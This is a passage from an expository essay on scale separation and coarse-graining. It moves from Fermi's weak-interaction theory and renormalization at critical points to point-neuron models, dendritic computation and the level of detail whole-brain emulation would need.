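where g is the strength of its coupling and q is the energy passed through it (strictly, a combination of energy and momentum), at most 0.106 GeV. The second term in the brackets is therefore at most (0.106/80)², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. If we drop it along with all the later ones, the calculated decay rate changes by about one part in a million. The W boson is gone, and a single constant proportional to g²/M² stands in for it.

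Enrico Fermi built a theory of this kind in the 1930s, half a century before anyone detected a W boson. Its constant had to be measured, but one measurement serves for many processes. For example, in the theory, decay rates grow as the fifth power of a particle's mass. The tau, another relative of the electron, is 16.8 times as heavy as the muon, so it should decay into an electron and neutrinos 1.35 million times as fast. About 18% of taus decay this way, which implies an average lifetime of 0.29 trillionths of a second, in agreement with experiment.

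The scales here have a gap between them, with a ratio S of about 750. The error falls as 1/S², faster than the 1/S of the two-variable example. At collision energies near 80 GeV the gap closes, every term in the series is as large as the first, and the theory fails.

The constant that replaces the W boson sets the strength of an interaction that physicists call irrelevant, because its effects shrink as the energy falls (equivalently, as the length scale grows). Electric forces are much stronger in most low-energy processes, but they can't turn a muon into an electron. If a modeler dropped the interaction because it was irrelevant, the model's muons would never decay.

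### Is a diverging length a gap?

Hillerbrand thinks critical points, like lasers, are tractable because of scale separation, a term she borrowed from the theory of critical phenomena. As a magnet approaches its critical temperature, its correlation length grows toward infinity. She treats this as the limiting case of a gap between scales, where the infinite correlation length alone determines the behavior of the whole system, much as the light in a laser determines the state of the atoms.

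MIT's *The Renormalization Group (Conceptual)* gives the standard physical account, in which the correlation length is the only important length near the critical point and microscopic lengths are irrelevant. When the temperature differs from its critical value by one part in ten thousand, the correlation length is already hundreds of times the spacing of the atoms.

However, this compares the largest fluctuations with the atoms and ignores the fluctuations of intermediate size. As with the eddies in turbulence, the patches just below any cut-off are nearly as large as those just above it, so the ratio S is close to one. Hillerbrand's reading would also imply that turbulence, her own counterexample, has scale separation, because the ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest grows without limit as the Reynolds number rises. She rightly says that turbulence has none.

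Before renormalization, the standard theory of critical points was Lev Landau's. Wilson explains that it has the same motivation as the equations of fluid flow, because it assumes that only atomic-scale fluctuations matter and that averaging over them leaves a smooth magnetization. A physicist should assume this if there is a gap between scales. The theory predicts 1/2 for both β and ν, but the measured value of β is about 1/3 and the actual value of ν is 0.63. According to Wilson, Landau's theory would be correct in a world with more than four dimensions, but in three dimensions fluctuations at intermediate scales make it inaccurate.

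It therefore seems better to say that critical points have no scale separation and that physicists can calculate their behavior anyway. If so, critical points are a counterexample to Hillerbrand's thesis that such calculations need a gap. They differ from turbulence in that each step of coarse-graining leads toward a fixed point with only a few relevant parameters. Nobody has found a comparable scheme that works for turbulence in general.

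### What explains universality

Philosophers disagree about which part of this account is explanatory. Robert Batterman also gives the diverging correlation length a central role, though not as a gap. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) reports his argument that without the divergence, each system would keep its own characteristic length, such as the spacing of its atoms, and there would be no way to compare different systems. Since the correlation length can be infinite only in an infinite system, his explanation seems to depend on something that doesn't exist.

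John Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence*, replies that what matters is a system with very many components, not an infinite one. The example of a magnet one centimeter across, with atoms 0.3 nanometers apart, supports him. Its correlation length reaches the size of the sample only when the temperature is within about one part in a trillion of its critical value. At all other temperatures, the magnet is practically indistinguishable from an infinite one. Batterman later clarified that the explanation needs infinities in the mathematics but no infinite magnets. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) disputes the need for even mathematical infinities, and sketches how to find fixed points without them. The chain of spins is an easy case of this approach. The chain's rule holds exactly for a closed ring with any even number of spins greater than two, and finding the fixed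 points takes only algebra.

A separate dispute is about what explains universality. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) presents Batterman's view that principled reasons for eliminating the details explain it. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger hold instead that the Ising model explains the behavior of real fluids and magnets because it shares certain features with them. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) builds on Batterman and describes a universality class as the set of systems whose suppressed differences do not change their critical behavior.

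The two views help a modeler in different ways. A modeler can use the shared features, such as dimension and symmetry, to decide what to copy. But the fact that two systems share some features doesn't show that their other differences are harmless. Showing that they are takes a calculation or an experiment of the kind Batterman emphasizes, because intuition easily goes wrong here, as the weak forces in ferromagnets show. When nobody knows the relevant features in advance, that calculation or experiment has to come first.

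### Which observables irrelevance protects

A gap and irrelevance both let a model leave out detail, but they allow it to predict different things. The laser and the magnet illustrate this because both have a threshold. In the laser, the gap made it possible to average over the atoms, and the resulting equation gave the pump strength at which the beam switches on. The corresponding shortcut for a magnet replaces each spin's neighbors with their average. On a square grid, this puts the critical K at 0.25 instead of 0.441, so the predicted critical temperature is 76% too high.

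Renormalization doesn't make the critical temperature, T_c, universal. Fisher points out that T_c usually depends on the irrelevant parameters too. For example, the Ising model has exactly the same exponents β and ν on a triangular grid as on a square one. But with the same coupling between neighbors, T_c is 60% higher on the triangular grid, because each spin has six neighbors instead of four.

The same division appears in other measurements. Near the critical point, the heat needed to warm a fluid by one degree rises sharply. The size of the rise depends on the fluid, but the ratio of its strength just above T_c to its strength just below is universal, at about 0.52. The University of Oxford's *An overview of the renormalization "group"* describes as a remarkable feature of the method that it shows precisely which quantities the simpler model gives exactly.

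The definition of scale separation that Greenspan and colleagues propose for neural networks covers both gaps between scales and irrelevance of detail, but what a model can reliably predict still depends on which of the two it uses. An Ising model with no information about mercury gives the correct critical exponent β for it, but a simulation has to include the forces between mercury atoms to predict mercury's critical temperature of 1,764 kelvin.

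## Is the neuron a natural cut-off?

Most large brain simulations place their cut-off at the neuron, or nerve cell. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Each one receives signals from thousands of others at its synapses, most of which lie on branching extensions called dendrites. The signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage near the cell body crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels along a fiber to its synapses with other neurons.

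The simplest models leave out the dendrites and treat the cell as a single point with one voltage. In a point neuron of this kind, each spike that arrives at a synapse changes the voltage by a fixed weight w, and the change then fades:

V(t) = Σₖ wₖ e^(−(t − tₖ)/τ)

The sum runs over all past input spikes, tₖ is when spike k arrived, and τ is typically about 20 milliseconds. When V reaches the threshold, the model cell fires and its voltage resets. The hypothesis is that a simulation could replace every neuron with such a rule, given suitable weights, without changing what the network does. The network's spikes and voltages would then be enough to predict its future, which is closure at the level of the neuron.

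The neuron is an attractive cut-off because a spike resembles a bit. A spike has nearly the same size however narrowly the voltage crossed the threshold, so the neuron usually doesn't pass on small errors in voltage. But a chip's clock makes it ignore small differences in timing, whereas a spike can occur at any moment. A chip is also designed to keep voltages out of the ambiguous middle range, while many neurons spend much of their time near the threshold, where a small error can decide whether they fire.

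*The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) points out that more biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic. When experimenters inject a current into a real neuron, point-neuron models reproduce the resulting spikes very well. However, a current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so such experiments test how a cell turns voltage into spikes but not how it combines thousands of separate inputs.

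### The complexity of one cell

Synapses on the same dendritic branch affect one another. The current through an excitatory synapse is proportional to the difference between the local voltage and a fixed value near 0 millivolts. If neighboring synapses have raised the local voltage from −70 to −35 millivolts, an ordinary synapse delivers half as much current. But many excitatory synapses also have NMDA receptors, which contain channels that magnesium ions block at low voltages. By the standard formula for this block, the same rise in voltage makes the channels 6.5 times as conductive, so the current through them more than triples. A point neuron gives each synapse a fixed weight, so it can't represent either effect.

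Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much complexity these interactions add. They fed random input spikes to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's output at each millisecond from the inputs alone. The size of the network needed is a rough measure of the cell's complexity.

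| Simulated cell | Network that fitted well | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron with 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Full pyramidal cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without. Most of the depth comes from NMDA receptors, since one layer was enough without them. Even then, the cell was more complex than a point neuron, because a single unit could not imitate it.

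The depth is only an upper limit, as Beniaguev and colleagues stress, because a better training method might find a smaller network. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers already perform close to the best. The depth needed also depends on the observable. *Dendrites and Efficiency* contrasts this work with earlier studies that tried to predict only a cell's average firing rate, for which two layers were enough. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research center at the Hebrew University, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, which matches five to seven layers of 128 units.

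These results count against the point neuron but support the neuron as a cut-off. The artificial network contains no ion channels or branches and runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, yet it predicts the cell's spikes from its recent inputs. In this case, then, a model can leave out the cell's interior if the rule that replaces it is complicated enough. A separation of timescales does not explain this. In the detailed simulation, NMDA currents fade over about 70 milliseconds, while a point neuron's voltage fades over 20 milliseconds, so the ratio S for a point neuron that omits these currents is about 0.3. A modeler can add slow currents to a point neuron as extra variables, but the effect of neighboring synapses is harder to add because a point neuron does not represent where synapses are on the cell.

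A score near 1 also hides errors, because spikes are rare. The point neuron in the table fired 2.1 times per second. At the threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues chose for one comparison, the artificial network predicted spikes in 0.2% of the milliseconds that had none. That is about two false alarms per second, or roughly one for every real spike, although many may be real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

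The synapses in these simulations also never change. In a living brain they strengthen and weaken with experience, partly in response to calcium signals within individual branches. A rule that predicts the next second's spikes may leave out what determines synaptic strength a month later.

The same group later studied what a cell could do with its dendrites. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) uses an artificial network as a stand-in for the detailed cell to find the best strengths and positions for its synapses. With these, a single simulated neuron classified images and sounds far better than a point neuron. It also solved 10-bit parity, deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are active. A point neuron that compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot do this, because switching any one input must reverse the answer. Performance fell sharply without NMDA receptors or the branching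 structure. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) describes a related study that attributes the complexity of human cortical neurons to the same two factors, dendrite shape and synaptic nonlinearity. These studies show what a cell could compute if an algorithm arranged its synapses, but a real brain may never use the full capacity.

Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* describes a 2026 experiment in which Attila Losonczy's team recorded voltages in different parts of single neurons while mice ran through virtual environments. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity generally matched the cell body's. After the team moved a reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity. In a new place, some dendrites began to represent the location before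 the cell body did.

A record of the cell body's activity alone would therefore not be closed in a new environment, because the dendrites carry information about what the cell body will do later. This is weaker evidence against the point neuron model, which also includes the cell's inputs. The dendrites may have responded first because their inputs changed first, and a point neuron with learning synapses might show a similar delay.

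### The effect of one cell and one spike

Stimulating a single neuron can change a rat's behavior, which should not happen if only averages over many neurons mattered. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) first trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. According to *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, the response was a lick. They then triggered short bursts of spikes in a single neuron. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, with an extra response in about 5% of trials on average. Cells that seemed to be inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones.

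In a follow-up, *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve detection of a touch. They conclude that the brain gives disproportionate weight to certain cells, including inhibitory ones. An average that counts every cell equally would lose this information.

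In 2010, London, Roth and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of the same brain area leads to about 28 further spikes in the cells it connects to. If each of those led to another 28, the total would pass 20,000 at the third step, and a cubic millimeter of cortex contains only several tens of thousands of neurons. Inhibition limits this growth in practice, but two brains that differ by a single spike may still soon differ in the timing of most of their spikes. The same applies to a brain and a simulation that produces one spike the brain doesn't. London and colleagues concluded that much of the variation in spike timing must be noise, and that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates. If so, an emulation could get individual spikes wrong as long as the rates stayed correct.

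However, there is evidence that some spike times are precise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. Over 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. A strong outside signal may keep erasing small differences, much as the recorded large eddies forced the small ones back to their original motion in simulations of turbulence. A cell far from the senses might have no such signal.

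*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers used light to trigger spikes in one neuron of an awake mouse while recording neighboring neurons. The added spikes quickly excited cells across a wide area. The researchers could use this response to work out where the spikes had started, despite large ongoing fluctuations. The effect of an extra spike on the network can therefore be distinguished from noise, at least for a short time.

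A point-neuron model includes spikes, so these experiments do not test it directly. They matter more for coarser cut-offs, because a model that contains only average firing rates cannot represent the one inhibitory cell whose activity makes a rat lick. The experiments also mean that a neuron-level simulation must be more accurate if its observable is the response in a single trial instead of the average over many.

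### Many parameters, one rhythm

Other circuits work despite large differences in their components. The pyloric network, which moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, has three kinds of neurons that fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different ion channels and synapses. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters, and some of these had little in common apart from the rhythm.

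Later models confirm this pattern, which biologists call degeneracy. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simplified circuits that burst in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the model allowed. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* maps the combinations of 31 parameters that are consistent with recordings from a crab, and notes that neural systems can be robust to some parameter changes but highly sensitive to others. For example, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* finds that the rhythm survives changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels.

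Rough values for these parameters may not be enough for a brain simulation. Only about 2% of the versions that Prinz and colleagues tried were successful, so a random choice would usually fail. The parameters can still vary widely because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Suppose a rhythm requires the product of two conductances to be 1. Then 0.2 and 5 work, as do 5 and 0.2, so each conductance can vary 25-fold. But their averages, 2.6 and 2.6, have a product of almost 7. A simulation that used average values from several animals could therefore fail even if every measurement was perfect.

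A degenerate parameter matters, but only in combination with others. This distinguishes it from a parameter that is irrelevant under renormalization, which a modeler can change on its own with little effect at large scales.

Circuits with the same rhythm can also respond differently to an intervention. In 2012, Tang, Taylor and colleagues warmed the pyloric circuits of crabs. The rhythms were similar at normal temperatures but broke down in different ways in different animals when the circuits got too hot. A model with three phases in a fixed order may be closed and accurate for the normal rhythm. Predicting the effect of heat requires the conductances, because each depends on temperature differently.

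### Coarse-graining a thousand neurons

If there were a wide gap just above the neuron, groups of cells should behave more simply and slowly than single cells do. In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) used a form of renormalization to look for this simplification. They recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, while a mouse ran along a virtual track. Because neurons connect over long distances, they paired the cells whose activity was most strongly correlated, rather than neighbors in space. They added each pair's signals, then repeated the process with the pairs. After eight steps, each variable represented 256 cells.

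If the cells were nearly independent, the activity of large groups would approach a bell curve. It settled into a different, roughly exponential shape and changed little as the groups grew. The chance that a whole group of K cells is silent also fell more slowly than independence would imply:

P(silent) = e^(−aK^0.87)

If the cells were independent, the exponent would be 1. For example, if each cell is silent 98% of the time, 256 independent cells would all be silent at once 0.6% of the time, but the formula gives about 8%.

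The time over which a group's activity stays correlated grew as K^0.11, where K is the number of neurons in the group, so each doubling lengthened it by only 8%. For a group of 256 neurons, it is less than twice as long as for a single neuron. If the trend continued, a tenfold difference would require about a billion neurons, more than ten times the number in a whole mouse brain. These results show no sign of a gap in timescale between single neurons and groups of them.

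Meshulam and colleagues found the same exponents, within error, in three mice. This suggests that the large-scale statistics do not depend on the details of each animal's wiring, and it encourages them to think that simpler theories of neural networks are possible. In a companion paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), they interpret the results as evidence for a nontrivial fixed point, like that of a magnet at its critical temperature.

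Whether the brain operates near a critical point is disputed. Meshulam and colleagues argue that the most fundamental test may be whether a distribution stays fixed under repeated coarse-graining. They also checked whether the scaling could arise simply because many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular location. A simulated population of independent place cells did not reproduce the scaling.

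In 2021, however, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman reproduced the scaling with model neurons that do not interact but respond to a few shared, slowly varying signals. If that is the explanation, the scaling reflects common input instead of a network tuned to a critical point. The single-neuron experiments in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* provide a different kind of evidence for criticality. A network near a critical point should respond widely to a small disturbance, and the networks in the mice did. But that response alone does not rule out other explanations.

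Even if the hippocampus is critical, this doesn't establish closure. The coarse-graining gives only the statistics of its activity, as it did for the magnet.

### Direct and higher-order information

In *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, Dehghani (2026) compares the point neuron to a coarse ruler. The measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler, because a long one skips the small bays. Dehghani argues that a neuron's apparent simplicity likewise depends on the resolution of the observation.

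The argument uses information theory. Let Y record whether a neuron fires, and let X be its inputs at some resolution. The uncertainty about Y, in bits, is its entropy H(Y). Seeing the inputs reduces this uncertainty by an amount that Dehghani calls the available information:

I_available = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Some of this information is accessible to an additive model, in which each input raises or lowers the log-odds of a spike by an amount that does not depend on the other inputs. The part that the best such model captures is the direct information. The rest is the higher-order information, which depends on combinations of inputs:

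I_available = I_direct + I_higher

The direct fraction is I_direct/I_available. A point neuron that sums its inputs belongs to the additive family, so a high direct fraction seems to suggest that the cell works like a point neuron.

Dehghani tests this inference with an imaginary neuron that has two branches with three synaptic contacts each. Every contact is active half the time, independently of the others. The neuron fires with a probability of 0.06, plus 0.40 for each branch on which all three contacts are active. Inputs have an effect only when they coincide, which is a simplified version of what NMDA receptors do.

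An observer measuring more coarsely sees one number per branch, the count of active contacts capped at 2. This observer can't distinguish two active contacts from three, although only three have any effect. When a branch's number is 2, all three contacts are active in one case out of four. The average probability of a spike is therefore 0.06 if neither branch's number is 2, 0.16 if one is, and 0.26 if both are. Each branch seems to add a little on its own. The coarsest observer sees only the average of the two branch numbers, which represents the cell body.

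| Observer sees | Available information (bits) | Direct fraction, straight-line model | Direct fraction, flexible additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six contacts | 0.157 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Two branches | 0.029 | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Cell body | 0.024 | 98.9% | 100% |

The straight-line model assumes that each step in a branch's reading has the same effect on the log-odds. That assumption is wrong here because going from 0 to 1 has no effect. The flexible model allows each reading to have any effect. It automatically reaches 100% at the cell body because there is only one number there, so no interactions are possible.

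As the view gets coarser, the neuron looks simpler, but 85% of the information about its output disappears. Dehghani uses the term "denominator trap" for the mistake of reading a high direct fraction as evidence of a simple mechanism. The fraction rises because coarse-graining removes higher-order information faster than direct information. This doesn't happen with every summary. If the cell body weights the branches 60 to 40 instead of equally, it keeps all the branch-level information, but the straight-line fraction drops from 98.9% to 78.4%.

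Dehghani acknowledges a limitation of the example. In a real neuron, the voltage where the spike starts largely determines whether the cell fires. In the example, the number representing the cell body is only a summary, and the spike isn't computed from it. The example therefore shows how a complex cell can look simple, but it doesn't estimate how much information a real cell's voltage loses.

Dehghani uses this framework to reinterpret an earlier analysis of recordings from the hippocampus and visual cortex of mice and from the worm *C. elegans*. In that analysis, an additive model based on relatively few other recorded cells explained more than 90% of the entropy of a neuron's output in mice, and 62% in the worm. This result appears to strongly support the point neuron.

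These figures are shares of the neuron's total entropy, not of the available information, so the denominator trap does not explain them. In the imaginary neuron, the flexible model's share of total entropy falls from 13.6% at the contacts to 3.7% at the cell body. The 90% in mice also limits what dendrites could add, because under the same conditions no hidden variable can improve the prediction by more than the remaining 10% of the entropy. An additive model may therefore be almost sufficient for predicting which cells fire in an undisturbed mouse.

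It still doesn't follow that the cells add up their inputs. The recorded cells may not be the ones that connect to the neuron, and a model can predict well even if it has the wrong form. Suppose a neuron fires only if inputs A and B are both active, and A and B are nearly always active together. A model that gives A a positive weight and ignores B will predict almost every spike. But if an experimenter activates A alone, the model will wrongly predict a spike.

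*Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) shows that this is a serious problem for recordings in which spikes are rare. In one simulation, the output depended only on a combination of inputs, with no direct effects. When the inputs were binary and strongly correlated, an additive model still captured 84% of the recoverable information. The paper proposes a test that keeps the neuron's response to each input pattern fixed but changes how much weight each pattern gets. A truly additive response should still look additive when rare patterns are weighted as heavily as common ones.

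Safaai and Sabatini applied the test to groups of cells from the mouse hippocampus, chosen because an additive model seemed to fit them well. About half no longer looked reliably additive when every input pattern had the same weight. According to Dehghani, the median direct fraction fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The result shows that a model can fit well because of which input patterns happened to occur during the recording. Safaai and Sabatini warn that these groups are not a representative sample, so the result does not show that half of all neurons depend on combinations of inputs.

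Dehghani concludes that whether a point neuron is adequate depends on the observable and on the perturbations of interest, as well as on the scale and the conditions. A model that forecasts spikes in one setting may fail to explain how a branch detects coincidences or how its synapses learn. In Dehghani's notation, a summary Z of the inputs X is sufficient if

P(Y|X) = P(Y|Z)

For the point neuron, Z is the weighted sum of the inputs. Researchers can test the condition by keeping the output fixed and measuring how much better they can predict it with finer variables, such as the voltages of individual branches. They can then inhibit one branch, or move the active inputs closer together, and check whether the simpler description still predicts the output.

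This condition is narrower than closure because it concerns one output at a time. A description could meet it while leaving out a slow change in the dendrites that will affect later outputs. A simulation that has to run on its own would need a description that also predicts those changes.

### Replacing populations with averages

In some models, the cut-off is well above the neuron. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) recommends a hierarchy of models with different amounts of biological detail, each able to predict behavior at its own resolution. Comparing the levels would show which details matter for a given behavior. According to *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022), one equation in the coarsest models can represent hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, and an ordinary desktop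 computer can solve the equations.

Many of these are mean-field models, which replace the separate inputs to each cell with an average. A simple version for one population is

τ dr/dt = −r + f(wr + I)

where r is the population's average firing rate, w is the strength with which its cells excite one another, I is the input from outside, and f gives the rate that a certain input would produce. The equation has closure by construction. Whether a real population behaves like this depends on how well the differences between its cells cancel.

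Suppose a neuron receives input from 1,000 cells that each fire 5 times per second at random. In 20 milliseconds it receives 100 spikes on average. If the cells are independent, this number typically varies by about 10, so the average is a good substitute for the input. But if the activity of every pair of cells has a correlation of 0.1, the number varies by about 100, as much as the average itself. A model based only on averages would then miss most of what drives the cell. Using averages in this way also gave the wrong critical temperature for the magnet. More elaborate mean-field models also track the size of the fluctuations, which helps if a few quantities of this kind can describe the fluctuations. The persistent correlations that Meshulam and colleagues found in the hippocampus suggest that a few quantities may not always be enough.

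Mean-field models can still work well for observables that cover the whole brain. EBRAINS's *Multiscale simulations successfully connect micro- and macro levels of brain activity* describes a 2025 study of anesthesia by Sacha, Tesler and colleagues. They began with models of single neurons, including the synaptic receptors that anesthetics act on. They used these to build networks of spiking neurons, then built mean-field models of the networks and connected many of those into a simulated brain. When they changed the receptors as anesthetics do, the simulated brain switched to slow waves like those of deep anesthesia and responded less to outside stimuli.

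This helps answer an objection to leaving out molecules. Einevoll and colleagues contrast the brain with a canister of gas, in which replacing one molecule with another makes no difference. In the brain, a change in a DNA molecule can have dramatic effects, as in Huntington's disease. But a large-scale model can be sensitive to molecular properties without tracking each molecule. In the anesthesia study, the drug appears as a change in a few parameters that describe the average behavior of many receptors, much as viscosity represents the effect of molecular collisions in the equations of fluid flow. An inherited mutation, which affects cells throughout the brain, might be modeled in a similar way.

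A memory is harder to include because it probably depends on which synapses have changed. Two people could have the same average synaptic strength in every brain region and remember different things. A mean-field model might correctly predict that both would produce slow waves under anesthesia, but it has no variables that could distinguish their memories.

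## Whole-brain emulation: the arguments and the simulations so far

A model that has to preserve one person's memories needs more detail than a population average, but nobody knows how much more. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a workable cut-off exists and suggested several possible levels for it. A simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes its strength might replace the synapse's chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. They thought a cut-off above the neuron, at small columns of cortical cells, was less likely. They also listed individual atoms as a possible level.

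With atoms on the list, the assumption is very hard to refute, but it may not help anyone build an emulation. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so simulating one second of brain activity would take about 10⁴¹ atom updates. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates per second would need about three million billion years. By contrast, Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reports that researchers have run a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. Sandberg and Bostrom list a separate assumption that a realistic computer can run whatever level the emulation needs. The practical dispute is therefore whether a workable cut-off exists at a level that is feasible to scan and run.

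They describe eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. From level 4 on, each level keeps the variables of the level before it and adds more.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and how the brain processes it, in high-level terms |
| 2. Brain regions | Functional areas and the connections between them |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
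| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion channels and ion concentrations in each part of a cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of groups of joined proteins |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these groups are inside the cell |
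| 10. Single molecules | The random behavior of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would require level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about more abstract models, and two others thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala expected that capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical messengers contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents were a small group who had come to discuss emulation and had no working examples to judge by. Later work on dendrites counts against the simplest version of level 4, but a more complicated rule for each neuron might still make it unnecessary to model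 the ion channels of level 5.

The level needed also depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom's most modest target for a running emulation is to produce a substantial range of typical brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep, and the level 3 models of anesthesia have already made some progress toward it. A more ambitious target is to produce the full range of human behavior and learning. A still more ambitious one is to emulate an individual. That emulation should keep most of the person's memories and behave more like the original brain than like any other.

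### Does separation need a designer?

The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that the brain has no level above its molecules at which it could be simulated. A phone's processor has a digital level that doesn't depend on its exact arrangement of atoms, but only because engineers designed it that way. Brains evolved, so Jones sees no reason to expect such a level in them.

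Jones adds that a brain's activity keeps changing its physical structure. Synapses strengthen and weaken in response to the signals they carry, so each needs its own parameters, which change over time. The changes depend on proteins that change shape in response to voltage or other molecules. In 1995 the biologist Dennis Bray pointed out that such a protein can act as a logic gate, since the presence of one chemical can determine whether it produces another. Jones concludes that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule, and that a true simulation would have to work at that scale. In *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* (2016), he allows that emulation would be possible if someone could separate the brain's logical operations from the molecular detail, though he sees no reason to expect those operations to map simply onto digital logic.

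In *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" are emulated people), the economist Robin Hanson answers that evolution also produces modular parts. Organs have distinct functions, and only a few properties of each cell matter to the organ it belongs to. Bones and lungs are made of molecules too, but nobody thinks we must model every molecule to understand them. To the objection that the brain rebuilds itself, he replies that engineers already have chips whose circuits they can rearrange by program. Hanson believes that a signal processor in particular has to keep its signals separate from its other physical properties, because otherwise it couldn't reliably turn inputs into the right outputs. He cites the 200,000 people who hear with artificial ears.

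Artificial ears are weaker evidence than they seem. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, while a healthy ear has thousands of sensory cells, and many users need months of practice to understand speech well. The implant works partly because the brain adapts to a crude replacement, but replacing the whole brain would leave nothing to adapt. Hanson's general argument is better, but it applies only to influences that disrupt the signal. If the concentration of some chemical carries useful information, natural selection will tend to preserve its effect on firing. So we should expect that a small share of the brain's physical variables matters, as Hanson says, but some of them may be chemical.

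Another reply to Jones is that scales can separate even in systems that were neither designed nor shaped by selection, such as the solar system. Scales do not separate in turbulence, which also has no designer, so a system's origin is a poor guide to whether it has a workable cut-off.

### Chemistry, noise and inputs

A more detailed version of the case against emulation says that a usable level must be simple enough to run on a real computer, self-contained enough to simulate without the details below it, and sufficient for the mind. According to this argument, there was no evolutionary pressure to produce such a level. Computers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. Separation also uses more energy, because a device built for a single task can exploit its own physics more directly. And since new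 biological mechanisms arise as small changes to old ones, they tend to involve whatever chemistry is already there.

However, a brain has to keep working while its parts change. Cells replace most proteins at a synapse within days or weeks, while some memories last for decades. Brains also survive fevers and the death of many cells. If thoughts and memories depended on the exact state of particular molecules, they could hardly survive these changes. Selection for robustness therefore favors some of the scale separation that, according to the argument, evolution had no reason to produce. But it favors robustness only to changes that brains commonly undergo. For example, a memory may survive the replacement of each protein by a new copy but still depend on the number of copies.

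The philosopher Rosa Cao gave more specific evidence in 2022 by listing the ways ATP, the molecule that powers cells, also affects signaling. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, use ATP to spread waves of calcium that influence neural activity. ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of another messenger, which can change a cell's responses in less than a second. A model that contains only spikes leaves all of this out, so it isn't strictly closed.

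But ATP could influence firing without playing a role in computation. If fluctuations in ATP only shift some spikes slightly at random, a brain might process information just as well without them. If ATP has a systematic effect, a modeler may be able to represent it with few variables. For example, adenosine builds up over hours, so one slowly changing number for each brain region might be enough to represent its effect on sleepiness. Critics answer that ATP depends in turn on temperature, blood flow and much else, so each variable added to the model requires others. But a modeler can stop adding variables once the remaining influences matter only through their averages or other simple statistics. Cao's examples don't establish where that point is. Finding it would take experiments that, for instance, hold ATP at its average level in one area and measure whether the neurons still respond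 to their inputs in the same way.

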